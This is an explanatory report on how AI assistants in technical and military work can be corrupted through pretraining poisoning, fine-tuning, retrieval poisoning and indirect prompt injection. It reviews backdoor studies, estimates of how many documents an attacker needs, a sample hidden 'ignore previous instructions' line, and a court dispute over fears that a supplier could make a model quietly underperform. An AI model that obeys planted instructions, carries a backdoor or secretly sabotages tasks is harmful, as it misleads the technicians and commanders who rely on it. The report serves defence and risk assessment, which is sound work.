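# Data poisoning and compromised retrieval: protecting AI advice in technical and military work

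## How an AI assistant's advice is produced and where it can be corrupted

AI assistants for technical work combine a large language model with information about the job at hand. The model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, writes the answer. The information may come from manuals, repair records, web pages or the equipment itself. People use these assistants to fix networks, write code and read security alerts. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military uses an AI decision support system called Maven for tasks that include targeting. Someone who can alter the text used to train the model, or the text it looks up, can sometimes make the assistant give wrong advice of their choosing.

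Captain Scott Pleasants, a Civil Affairs officer in the US Army Reserve, imagines a communications failure during a military crisis in Small Wars Journal's *The AI Battlespace* (2026). A cyber specialist, under pressure, asks an AI system how to restore communications, gets a detailed and confident answer that looks technically sound, and applies it at once. Hours later the system collapses. Unknown to the specialist, the answer contained a subtle flaw introduced through manipulated data sources or malicious prompts in outside systems. Pleasants does not say which route the attacker took. This is a serious gap for anyone responsible for such a system, because the routes differ in who can use them, how long the damage lasts and how many people get the bad advice.

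### A question about a radio

To compare the routes, suppose a maintenance unit has an assistant that helps technicians repair a field radio network. The assistant draws on the manufacturer's manuals, past repair tickets, web pages and device logs. Logs are a form of telemetry, which also includes the alerts, measurements and traces that a system records about itself. A technician writes that the radios at a relay site keep losing contact with each other after a restart, and asks what to check.

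Part of the right answer is a timeout, which is how long a radio waits for a reply before it treats a neighbour as lost. Suppose the correct value on this network is 30 seconds, and an attacker wants the assistant to recommend 3. At 3 seconds the radios link up on a quiet workbench, but on a busy network replies come late, so radios drop neighbours that are working. Reconnecting then adds traffic, which delays replies further.

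### Pretraining

An attacker can first plant the wrong value during pretraining, long before the technician types anything. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and it mostly uses text from the web. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion of these internal numbers. Developers scrape this text from a wide range of sources they do not control, and no developer can have people read it all.

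Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. At this stage the attacker writes or edits pages that a developer is likely to collect. A crude attacker would spread the 3-second timeout across the web and hope that the model learns it. A more careful one would want a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style or a situation, so a backdoored model might give everyone the correct timeout except when the question names a certain relay site. Souly and colleagues (2025) observe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor because the evaluators would have to hit on the trigger. In their experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a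 simple backdoor in models of every size they tried. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes attacks in which any question about a chosen concept sets off the behaviour.

A change made at the training stage lasts as long as the model stays in service, and sometimes longer. Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, for example, and *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) explains that a poisoned passage caught in such a copy persists for months or years after editors have corrected the live page. Later training does not reliably remove the change either. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both further training by downstream users and extra safety training. Changes at this stage also reach further than those made by any other route, because many products are built on a small number of models. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint guidance from American, British, Australian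 and New Zealand agencies, warns that bad material in one model can compromise any model built on it.

It is much less clear how often this happens outside laboratories. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" but also writes that attacks on the training stages remain largely theoretical in deployed language models. The cases in the memorandum fit the more cautious statement better. One is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot whose users taught it to misbehave in 2016. Two rest on researchers' demonstrations, and the last is a Russian-linked network that places manipulated stories where models may later pick them up. None involves a deployed model giving planted technical advice. Most evidence about these attacks comes from experiments, which usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. A high rate means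 that the attack worked under the experiment's conditions, which often give the attacker a good deal of help.

### Fine-tuning

A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not yet much of an assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to give it a skill or manner. In the usual sequence, which NIST sets out, people write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers, and further training rewards the kind they preferred. An organisation that buys a model can add its own round of fine-tuning. The maintenance unit might use several thousand closed repair tickets so that the assistant learns local equipment names and habits.

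The attacker now needs access to far fewer people and files. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. An insider who can edit old tickets could also poison the data. Because the dataset is small and close to the subject, a handful of tickets recording a 3-second timeout makes up a larger part of what the model learns about that radio than it would among trillions of tokens. The change lasts until someone retrains from a clean copy of the model. It affects everyone who uses that version, which means one unit if the unit did the fine-tuning and every customer if the vendor did.

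Even if the data is clean, a supplier, or someone posing as one, can alter the model's internal numbers directly at this stage and hand over the altered model. NIST calls this model poisoning, and a search of the unit's own tickets would not reveal it.

### Retrieval

A model's training data does not include last week's tickets, so most assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a document store, which holds manuals, tickets, notes and other texts, for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. NIST points out that RAG lets an organisation change the information its assistant uses without retraining the model. An attacker who can write to the store can change that information in the same way.

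The search works by similarity of meaning. Software cuts each document into short passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serves as coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. A separate model, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, assigns these positions. It puts "Radio loses neighbours after restart" near "link drops following power cycle", although the two share no words. The software converts the technician's question in the same way and retrieves the passages nearest to it. A common measure of nearness treats two embeddings as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if the texts are unrelated. Many systems then re-rank the shortlist with a second program.

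This procedure measures whether a passage is about the question but cannot measure whether the passage is true. Two tickets that are identical except that one says 3 seconds and the other says 30 will be placed at almost the same point.

Retrieval poisoning is placing or altering texts in a document store or on the web so that an assistant retrieves them and repeats their errors. It can work even when the model itself has not been tampered with. The planted text must be similar enough to the expected question for the software to select it, and must then lead the model to the wrong answer. PoisonedRAG, the best-known demonstration, achieved both with a small number of crafted documents, as *TRIS* (2026) describes.

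The planted text keeps affecting answers until someone removes it. If the software has copied a web page into the store, correcting the original page does not help until the software copies it again. A false ticket affects the technicians who search that store and ask about that fault, while a false web page can affect any assistant that finds it. Some assistants also save and search notes from earlier conversations, so a bad entry can resurface in later sessions.

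Researchers have put much more work into attacks that plant material before retrieval than into defences at that stage. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks on RAG systems, of which 42 begin at that stage, compared with only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about defence. Counts of papers are a poor guide to how often real attackers plant material this way, but the imbalance matters to anyone choosing a defence.

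### The context and the answer

The software now combines the developer's standing instructions, the technician's question, the retrieved passages, and in this case a page of logs from the relay site into one run of text. This is the context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers. The model produces the answer one token at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it.

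Nothing in that process marks which parts of the text are orders and which are evidence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the system may obey. This is called indirect prompt injection. The assistant reads material with instructions hidden in it and may follow them as if its user had given them. In the radio example, a ticket or log entry could contain a sentence meant for the assistant and not for the technician. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this weakness, and warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. An adaptive attacker,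 meaning one who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it, would reword the instruction to avoid the listed phrases.

An injected instruction may affect only one answer to one technician. Its effect lasts longer if its text stays in the document store or the assistant saves the result to its memory. The attack is fast because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run. Anyone whose words end up in a ticket or a log can try it.

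The technician sees a few paragraphs in one uniform style and cannot tell whether "3 seconds" came from pretraining, fine-tuning, a ticket or an instruction hidden in a log. The error can also spread. If the technician sets the value and the link comes up, the closed ticket records 3 seconds as the fix. That ticket joins the document store, and perhaps next year's fine-tuning data. Hershkovitz describes the general pattern, in which poisoned material that an assistant only looked up ends up in a model's weights after later training.

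### Planted errors and ordinary ones

Assistants also make mistakes without any attacker. A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces although nobody planted it. For example, a model asked about an uncommon radio may give a timeout typical of other radios because that number is a likely continuation of the text. A genuine but outdated document causes a different problem. Perhaps 3 seconds was correct for the previous version of the radio's software, and the assistant repeated a manual that nobody withdrew. The table of risks in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists hallucination under the writing of the answer, and lists stale documents and poisoned document stores separately under retrieval.

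All of these look the same on the technician's screen. Telling them apart requires provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and when. Without that record, an investigator who finds the bad ticket can't tell whether a colleague mistyped a digit or an attacker changed it. The cause matters for judging the risk as well as for assigning blame. Ordinary errors occur more or less at random, so an average error rate describes them fairly well. But an attacker chooses which question to target, and might choose one that technicians ask only when the network is already failing, so an assistant that answers 99 questions in 100 correctly could still be wrong on that one.

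The names for these attacks are not settled. NIST classifies PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls something the system reads while running. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates false data planted in a data store from outside text that carries instructions to the model. This distinction is more useful to a defender, because a filter that looks for commands will find none in a ticket that only states the wrong number.

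### Why a wrong number is harder to see than nonsense

The 3-second answer is dangerous because the rest of it is correct. It names the right menu, lists the steps in a sensible order and mentions a fault the technician has already noticed. Each correct detail makes the technician more likely to trust the next one. If poisoning made the assistant produce nonsense, the technician would stop using it.

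Studies suggest that people often miss errors in AI answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors in chatbot answers as the answers became more plausible and fluent, and adds that people under time pressure rely on these cues instead of checking. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that users' trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Undetected omissions are a problem in technical work because a missing warning can do as much harm as a wrong value. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students caught obvious mistakes in subjects they knew but missed subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects, where they most needed help.

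This evidence applies only partly to the radio unit. An experienced technician may know that 3 seconds is too short and can open the manual, which a person judging a chatbot's essay usually cannot do. But the people who rely most on the assistant will tend to be those who don't know the right value. They will most naturally check it by setting the timeout and seeing whether the radios connect, and on the bench the radios do connect.

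## Listing who can influence the system, in civilian and military use

A technician who reads "3 seconds" on a screen has no time to work out who could have put it there, but the person responsible for the assistant can do this in advance by listing its inputs. An input is anything that shapes the answer, including the model, the documents it can retrieve and its standing instructions. For each input, the list records who can change it, what access they need, how long a change lasts, what decision depends on it, and who would notice an error.

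An administrator can start with a real question, save the full context the model received for it, and trace each passage to the file, page or device it came from. The administrator then checks who uploaded each file, from where, and with whose account. This tends to reveal people nobody had realized could add text to the system. For example, a log line may contain a device name that someone else chose. Some ticket systems turn incoming email into tickets, so a person without an account can add text to the document store.

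For the imagined radio unit, the inventory might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | Access needed | How long a change lasts | What depends on it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its developer, its supplier, authors of web pages used in training | A job at either firm, or a public web page | Until the unit replaces the model | Every answer | Probably nobody in the unit |
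| Fine-tuning set | Technicians, the contractor who prepares it | Edit rights to closed tickets | Until someone retrains from a clean copy | Answers about local equipment | A reviewer who compares it with the manual |
| Manuals | The manufacturer, whoever uploads files | A vendor account or upload rights | Until someone replaces the file | Settings such as the timeout | A technician with a separate copy |
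| Repair tickets | Every technician, some email senders | An ordinary login, or none | Until someone corrects the ticket | Diagnosis of repeat faults | The technician who closed the ticket |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit | None inside the unit | Until the page and any stored copy change | Workarounds missing from the manual | Probably nobody in the unit |
| Device logs | Anyone who can make the radio record text | Access to the radio network | One answer, or longer if a ticket quotes the log | Judging what is wrong now | An operator at the radio |
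| Saved notes | Any user, through the assistant | An ordinary login | Until someone deletes the note | Later conversations | A user who reads the notes |
| Standing instructions | The developer, administrators | An administrator's account | Until someone edits them | Every answer | A second administrator |

In this example the repair tickets need attention first. Almost everyone in the unit can write to them, and a false ticket can stay in the system for years. The unit also fine-tunes the assistant on old tickets, so one edit can reach it through both retrieval and training. The base model is worse in one respect, since nobody in the unit would notice a change, but the unit can do less about it. It can choose the supplier carefully and run tests, though these may miss a backdoor's trigger.

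The last column is the hardest to fill in honestly. Hershkovitz warns that human analysts and AI systems can share the same distortion when they rely on the same corrupted source. A technician who checks the assistant's answer against the PDF it retrieved confirms only that the assistant copied correctly. The column should therefore name someone with a separate source, such as a printed manual or a radio on a busy network.

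Even a person with a good source to check against may not think to use it, because a small alteration looks like a clerical slip. *Killer Apps* (Feldman, Dant and Foulds, 2024) takes its idea from a sabotage manual that the US Office of Strategic Services wrote during the Second World War. The manual encouraged people in enemy territory to slow down organisations through small acts that passed for ordinary incompetence. The researchers had GPT-4 make similarly subtle changes to emails from the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed energy company's correspondence. In the example they print, GPT-4 altered a request for documents about a power plant. It changed the plant's name from Lincoln to Washington, moved an emissions test from May to June 2000, slightly changed the testing firm's name, and added requests for two more sets of records. The researchers also had the model give part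 of a working program confusing variable names and unclear, slightly wrong comments. They report that the code still did the same job, so tests that look for errors would not catch the change.

Feldman and colleagues showed that a model could make such changes cheaply. They did not test whether readers would miss the changes, and they assumed an attacker who could already intercept and alter an organisation's messages. Their work is still relevant to the inventory, which should include emails and code comments whenever an assistant can search them.

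### What armed forces have fielded

The largest military deployments are general office assistants. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. It began with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The ChatGPT version is for unclassified, document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

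Use of the portal has grown quickly, though the counts differ. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior research official, who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used it almost every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, reports a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. By either count, this is one of the largest groups of people taking advice from a handful of models. Mazol also said the department will put such models on its secret and top-secret networks.

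An inventory of who can influence GenAI.mil would have to begin with the public web. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the launch announcement from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), presents Gemini's use of RAG and Google Search as a way to make answers reliable and greatly reduce hallucinations. Search results can correct a fact that a model has made up, but they also let anyone who can publish a web page contribute text to a military assistant. The announcement stresses that the tools have Impact Level 5 security certification, which covers the storage and processing of sensitive unclassified data and gives no assurance that a retrieved page is true.

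The next group of writers is the department's own staff, who can upload files and build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up by a user for a particular job. They can also build agents, which are assistants that carry out a series of steps. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that staff had recently created 100,000 agents, and by late June CDAO (2026) put the number in the hundreds of thousands. If an agent relies on an altered file, everyone who uses the agent gets the error, and its creator may be the only person who knows which file it reads.

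According to the same CDAO notice, GenAI.mil would take over the data of GAMECHANGER, a search engine holding more than 50,000 defence policy documents. Each should have a known issuing office, so its origin should be much easier to establish than that of a file uploaded by one of 1.7 million users.

Planning and intelligence tools have fewer users and support weightier decisions. Palantir's Maven combines separate data streams and intelligence for commanders. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, as the United States fought Iran in Operation Epic Fury. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Stanley offered the figure as proof of success, but it measures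 speed and doesn't show how often Maven was wrong or how much any strike depended on it. For the inventory, this pace raises the question of how long anyone had to check each target.

Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported in October that every Marine Corps command could now use Maven. Stanley's office says it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. One well-guarded system may be easier to defend than ten neglected ones. But if the old systems drew on separate data, analysts can no longer catch errors by comparing their results.

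### An offline assistant in the Brazilian Air Force

Some units cannot use a hosted model, because their material is classified or they lose their connections in the field. A contributor to War on the Rocks who has served in cyber and special operations argues that the Pentagon's reliance on closed commercial models favours centralised planning over units that must act when cut off. Offline assistants are meant to fill that gap. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) give the best public description of one in their pilot study, published in September, of a RAG assistant they built for the Brazilian Air Force. It is a research system, and the paper reports no operational use.

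The assistant helps image analysts identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance photographs by finding the relevant passages in a technical manual. Everything runs on local hardware. The assistant re-ranks the 20 passages nearest to a question and passes at most five to the model that writes the answer. Each passage includes its document title and page number so the analyst can look it up.

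Four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, using only the manual. Three answered all ten questions correctly and the fourth got eight. They took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant, using the Qwen 2.5 model, also got eight right and took 7.1 minutes.

The abstract describes this as matching the human score, but eight was the lowest score among the four analysts, who averaged 9.5. The assistant finished in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it had to justify each answer in two to four lines, which the researchers consider essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes and still got eight right. Most of the speed advantage therefore disappears when the assistant provides reasoning that an analyst can check. A smaller model, Llama 3.1, got seven right with letters alone and five with justifications.

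With only ten questions and four people, these differences are weak evidence. The analysts did all their work without the assistant, including a reconnaissance report they rated as mentally demanding, and the researchers plan to test assisted work later. Nobody tried to attack the system, but the study describes its design in enough detail for a reader to fill in most of an inventory, which is rare for a military system.

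### What isolation stops and what it leaves open

Cutting an assistant off from the internet removes web pages from the table, at least as a live source. A stranger can no longer edit a page and have the assistant repeat the change within hours. A hidden instruction cannot make the assistant send documents to an outside address. The supplier also cannot change the model remotely, as it could with a hosted one, so the downloaded copy stays the same until somebody carries in a replacement.

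Dantas and colleagues tested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Outside companies had trained these models before the system went offline, so any backdoor in them would still be there. The assistant also depends on three smaller imported models that an inventory could easily miss. One turns passages into embeddings and another re-ranks the results, so together they determine what the main model reads. The third writes captions for the manual's diagrams, and the software stores each caption with the surrounding text. A wrong caption would then appear in the store under the title and page number of an official manual whose own text was correct. The study gives no reason to suspect any of these models, but they belong in the inventory because the assistant's answers depend on them.

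Manuals also come in from outside, on a disk or through a controlled transfer. The Brazilian software clears its saved search results whenever someone uploads or changes a document so that analysts always get the latest guidance, which means a false update would take effect just as quickly as a real one.

Insiders can also influence the system. An analyst who gives one of this assistant's answers a thumbs-down can add a comment, which the software turns into a standing rule for later answers. It keeps up to 15 such rules. During testing, one reviewer asked for target descriptions in numbered lists, and the assistant was producing them within two turns. This is a convenient way to adapt a model without retraining it, but it lets people with an ordinary login add to the standing instructions, which the radio unit's table reserves for developers and administrators. The paper describes no approval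 step between comment and rule, though one would be easy to add.

Isolation also keeps out corrections. If the manufacturer of the field radio finds a wrong timeout in a manual, a connected unit may get the notice the same day, while an isolated unit has to wait until someone brings it in. Until then, the isolated unit has fewer outside sources that might reveal the problem.

### What defence writers claim

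Hershkovitz's memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies is the most systematic treatment of poisoning as a national security problem. Israel's cyber directorate and its Ministry of Defense supported the work. The memorandum divides an AI system into three layers. Information enters at the data layer, training turns it into behaviour at the algorithm layer, and people act on the results at the application layer. In the radio example, a false ticket enters at the data layer, a supplier's altered model enters at the algorithm layer, and the technician sets the timeout at the application layer. This division helps explain to a commander why clean documents cannot make up for a tampered model. It is less useful for assigning work, because tickets, web pages and manuals all belong to the data layer even though different people can write to each.

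Hershkovitz argues that poisoning can be easier than a conventional cyberattack because the attacker need not break into a classified system and may only have to leave corrupted material where a future system will collect it. This is plausible for models trained on the open web, but for a document store it depends on how carefully people choose what they add. The memorandum also advises mission leaders to assume that some poisoning will happen and to plan for working with doubtful information, which is sensible whether attacks turn out to be common or rare.

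In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should covertly poison the military AI systems of adversaries such as China and Russia. Conti bases the legal case on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the government's role. Conti holds that degrading an adversary's reconnaissance or targeting software fits this definition, even in peacetime. The president must approve each covert operation through a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress.

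At most, this would establish authority under American law. Conti does not discuss whether altering another state's systems would violate its sovereignty, an obvious objection under international law. He does discuss the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Conti accepts that these rules do not bind covert action outside armed conflict, but recommends following them as policy. Following them would be hard with a public dataset, because civilian developers, including American ones, may train on the same files. Conti also concedes that a corrupted system might misfire and harm civilians, and that the adversary could then blame the United States.

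Defenders can use the post to see which route an informed advocate of attack would choose. Conti expects the most success from an engineer inside the adversary's own AI programme, but calls this the hardest and riskiest option. Conti also warns that the United States is exposed too, because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. Most of the post's examples concern software that classifies images or terrain. An assistant that gives written advice differs in some ways, but the same insider could tamper with it.

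Both works are arguments rather than military doctrine, and the communications failure that Pleasants describes in Small Wars Journal is imagined. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes data poisoning among failures that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models and that could plausibly affect military decision support. No case of poisoned AI advice in military use appears to be publicly confirmed. Hershkovitz's four main cases are all civilian, and Conti cites no actual poisoning operation by any government. Armed forces would have good reasons to keep such a case secret, and a victim might never find out. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, but it does mean that nobody can give a commander a base rate.

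### The supplier as a source of influence

A model's supplier has wider access to it than any outside attacker. In 2026 the Pentagon made that point about Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems.

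The government told the courts that it no longer trusted Anthropic. The government argued, in Lawfare's summary, that the company might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to act on its own moral views, and that these guardrails could endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic called the designation arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company also claimed the government was shutting it out for disagreeing, and warned that the same could happen to any contractor whose views the government disliked.

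The case went to two courts because the Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes. One of these, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the other designation before a federal judge in San Francisco and won in August, when the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The Pentagon then told the appeals court that this ruling had no bearing on the designation before it because the two were separate actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

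On September 25 the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

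Katsas's sentence is about whether the fear was reasonable and does not state that Anthropic had manipulated Claude. The California ruling was based on the government's motives. The feared harm also differs from the one in the radio example. A user may be annoyed when a model openly refuses a task but at least knows about it, whereas a user whose model quietly does the task badly is in the technician's position. Both sides could read the assurances that Anthropic asked for, and an inventory can easily record such terms. A hidden limit would be much harder to find, whether a company added it on principle or an intruder added it out of malice.

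Removing one supplier does not remove the problem, since Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI have the same kind of access to the models they provide to GenAI.mil. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid dependence on any single vendor. Having several models also lets staff compare answers, although developers collect much of their training text from the same web, so a false page could mislead more than one model. The radio unit is more likely to have a single supplier. Its entry for the base model should record the date of every update, who approved it, and whether the unit can keep running the old version while it tests the new one.

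## Screening training data collected from the web

The radio unit's inventory lists people who write web pages among those who can influence its base model. The unit can do little about them, but the model's developer can, because it decides which pages to collect and which to discard before training. This screening removes a lot of junk, but it is based mostly on how a text is written, so a fluent page that recommends a 3-second timeout gets through about as easily as one written in good faith.

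### How a false page becomes training text

Most pretraining text is collected by a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for the open training corpus Dolma 3 and all the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

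Developers then curate the copies. Software extracts the main text of each page, leaving out elements such as menus. It identifies the language, applies rules on features such as length and repetition, and removes near-duplicates. Often a small classifier also scores the quality of the writing. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several public pipelines in *Anti-AI in the Wild* and concluded that the pipelines keep documents because of their format, without checking whether the content is correct.

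People can get false text into a crawl by publishing it on their own sites, as the Russian-linked Pravda network does with manipulated news stories. They can also edit a site that accepts public edits, take over a lapsed web address, or comment on someone else's page. A site's owner can also serve false text to crawlers.

Some website owners already feed faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, supplies them with a stream of faulty text and code for this purpose. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's stated aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" but doubts whether many sites will take part or whether AI companies will struggle to filter out the material. Zhang and colleagues later collected 2,000 responses from the service and checked 322 of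 them by hand. They found at least one defect in 68% of those, such as a false claim, broken logic or a call to a software function that does not exist.

Some output from such tools has reached the archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that served such output. They also found one page in FineWeb, though it came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless series of linked pages of generated nonsense. Nobody has shown that this material made a deployed model worse. Poison Fountain is also meant to damage models generally, whereas the attacker in the radio example wants one particular wrong answer.

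### How many documents an attacker needs

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, larger models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random points and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

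The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. A fixed share of 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens.

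This is good evidence that a developer cannot rely on the size of its dataset for protection. It does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to give the wrong timeout for one radio. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, since the model responds the same way whatever the question. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A model that recommended 3 seconds for one radio but gave sound advice about everything else would have to learn a specific falsehood, possibly despite correct pages on the same subject in its training data. Souly and colleagues say they studied a "narrow subset of backdoors" and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

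They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including poisoned data meant to make an assistant that operates a computer issue an attacker's command when it encounters a trigger. They then put the models through three rounds of clean training. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest model still issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. With a rare string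 of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The researchers gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the command, so both figures overstate how often a single try would succeed.

That dose was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut it to 2,500, with the rare string as trigger, the harmful command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, even with 32 tries. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish. The documents in the two experiments differed in length and design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

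Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. They say that a particularly worrying case would be a coding assistant that adds subtle flaws fitted to each program it edits, and that nobody yet knows whether such behaviour would last as well. A wrong timeout falls somewhere between these cases because it is a fixed value but can do harm only in an otherwise competent answer about the right equipment.

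### From a comment box to the training set

These experiments put the poison directly into the training data. An outside attacker has to get it through the crawl and the curation first. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one route, public comments on other people's websites, with a method they call HalfLife. It multiplies the probabilities of three events:

*chance of inclusion = chance that the page has comments × chance that the comment reaches the extracted text × chance that the page survives the filters*

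To get the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with their own text, without touching any live site, and ran a common extraction program. It kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. They then applied the filters from Dolma 3, and 5.5% of the pages survived. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

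At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents in a finished corpus. The paper also gives the rate as 0.15%, which would lower the figure to about 167,000. Both rates exceed Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents.

The figure of 190,000 can overstate or understate the work an attacker would face. It counts pages drawn at random, 96.6% of which have no comments, so someone who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 of them. But the calculation assumes that every page with comments will accept a new one. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages took comments without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to go through about 820,000 random pages. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, which would stop some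 comments.

The figure of 250 also doesn't transfer well from one study to the other, because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words on pages otherwise full of someone else's text. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that size would poison a model.

Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out online advertising as another route for poisoning, although it also lets strangers put material on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. The saved page usually holds only an empty space, which a separate program fills when a person opens the page. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages fully, as a browser would, they extracted no text written by an advertiser.

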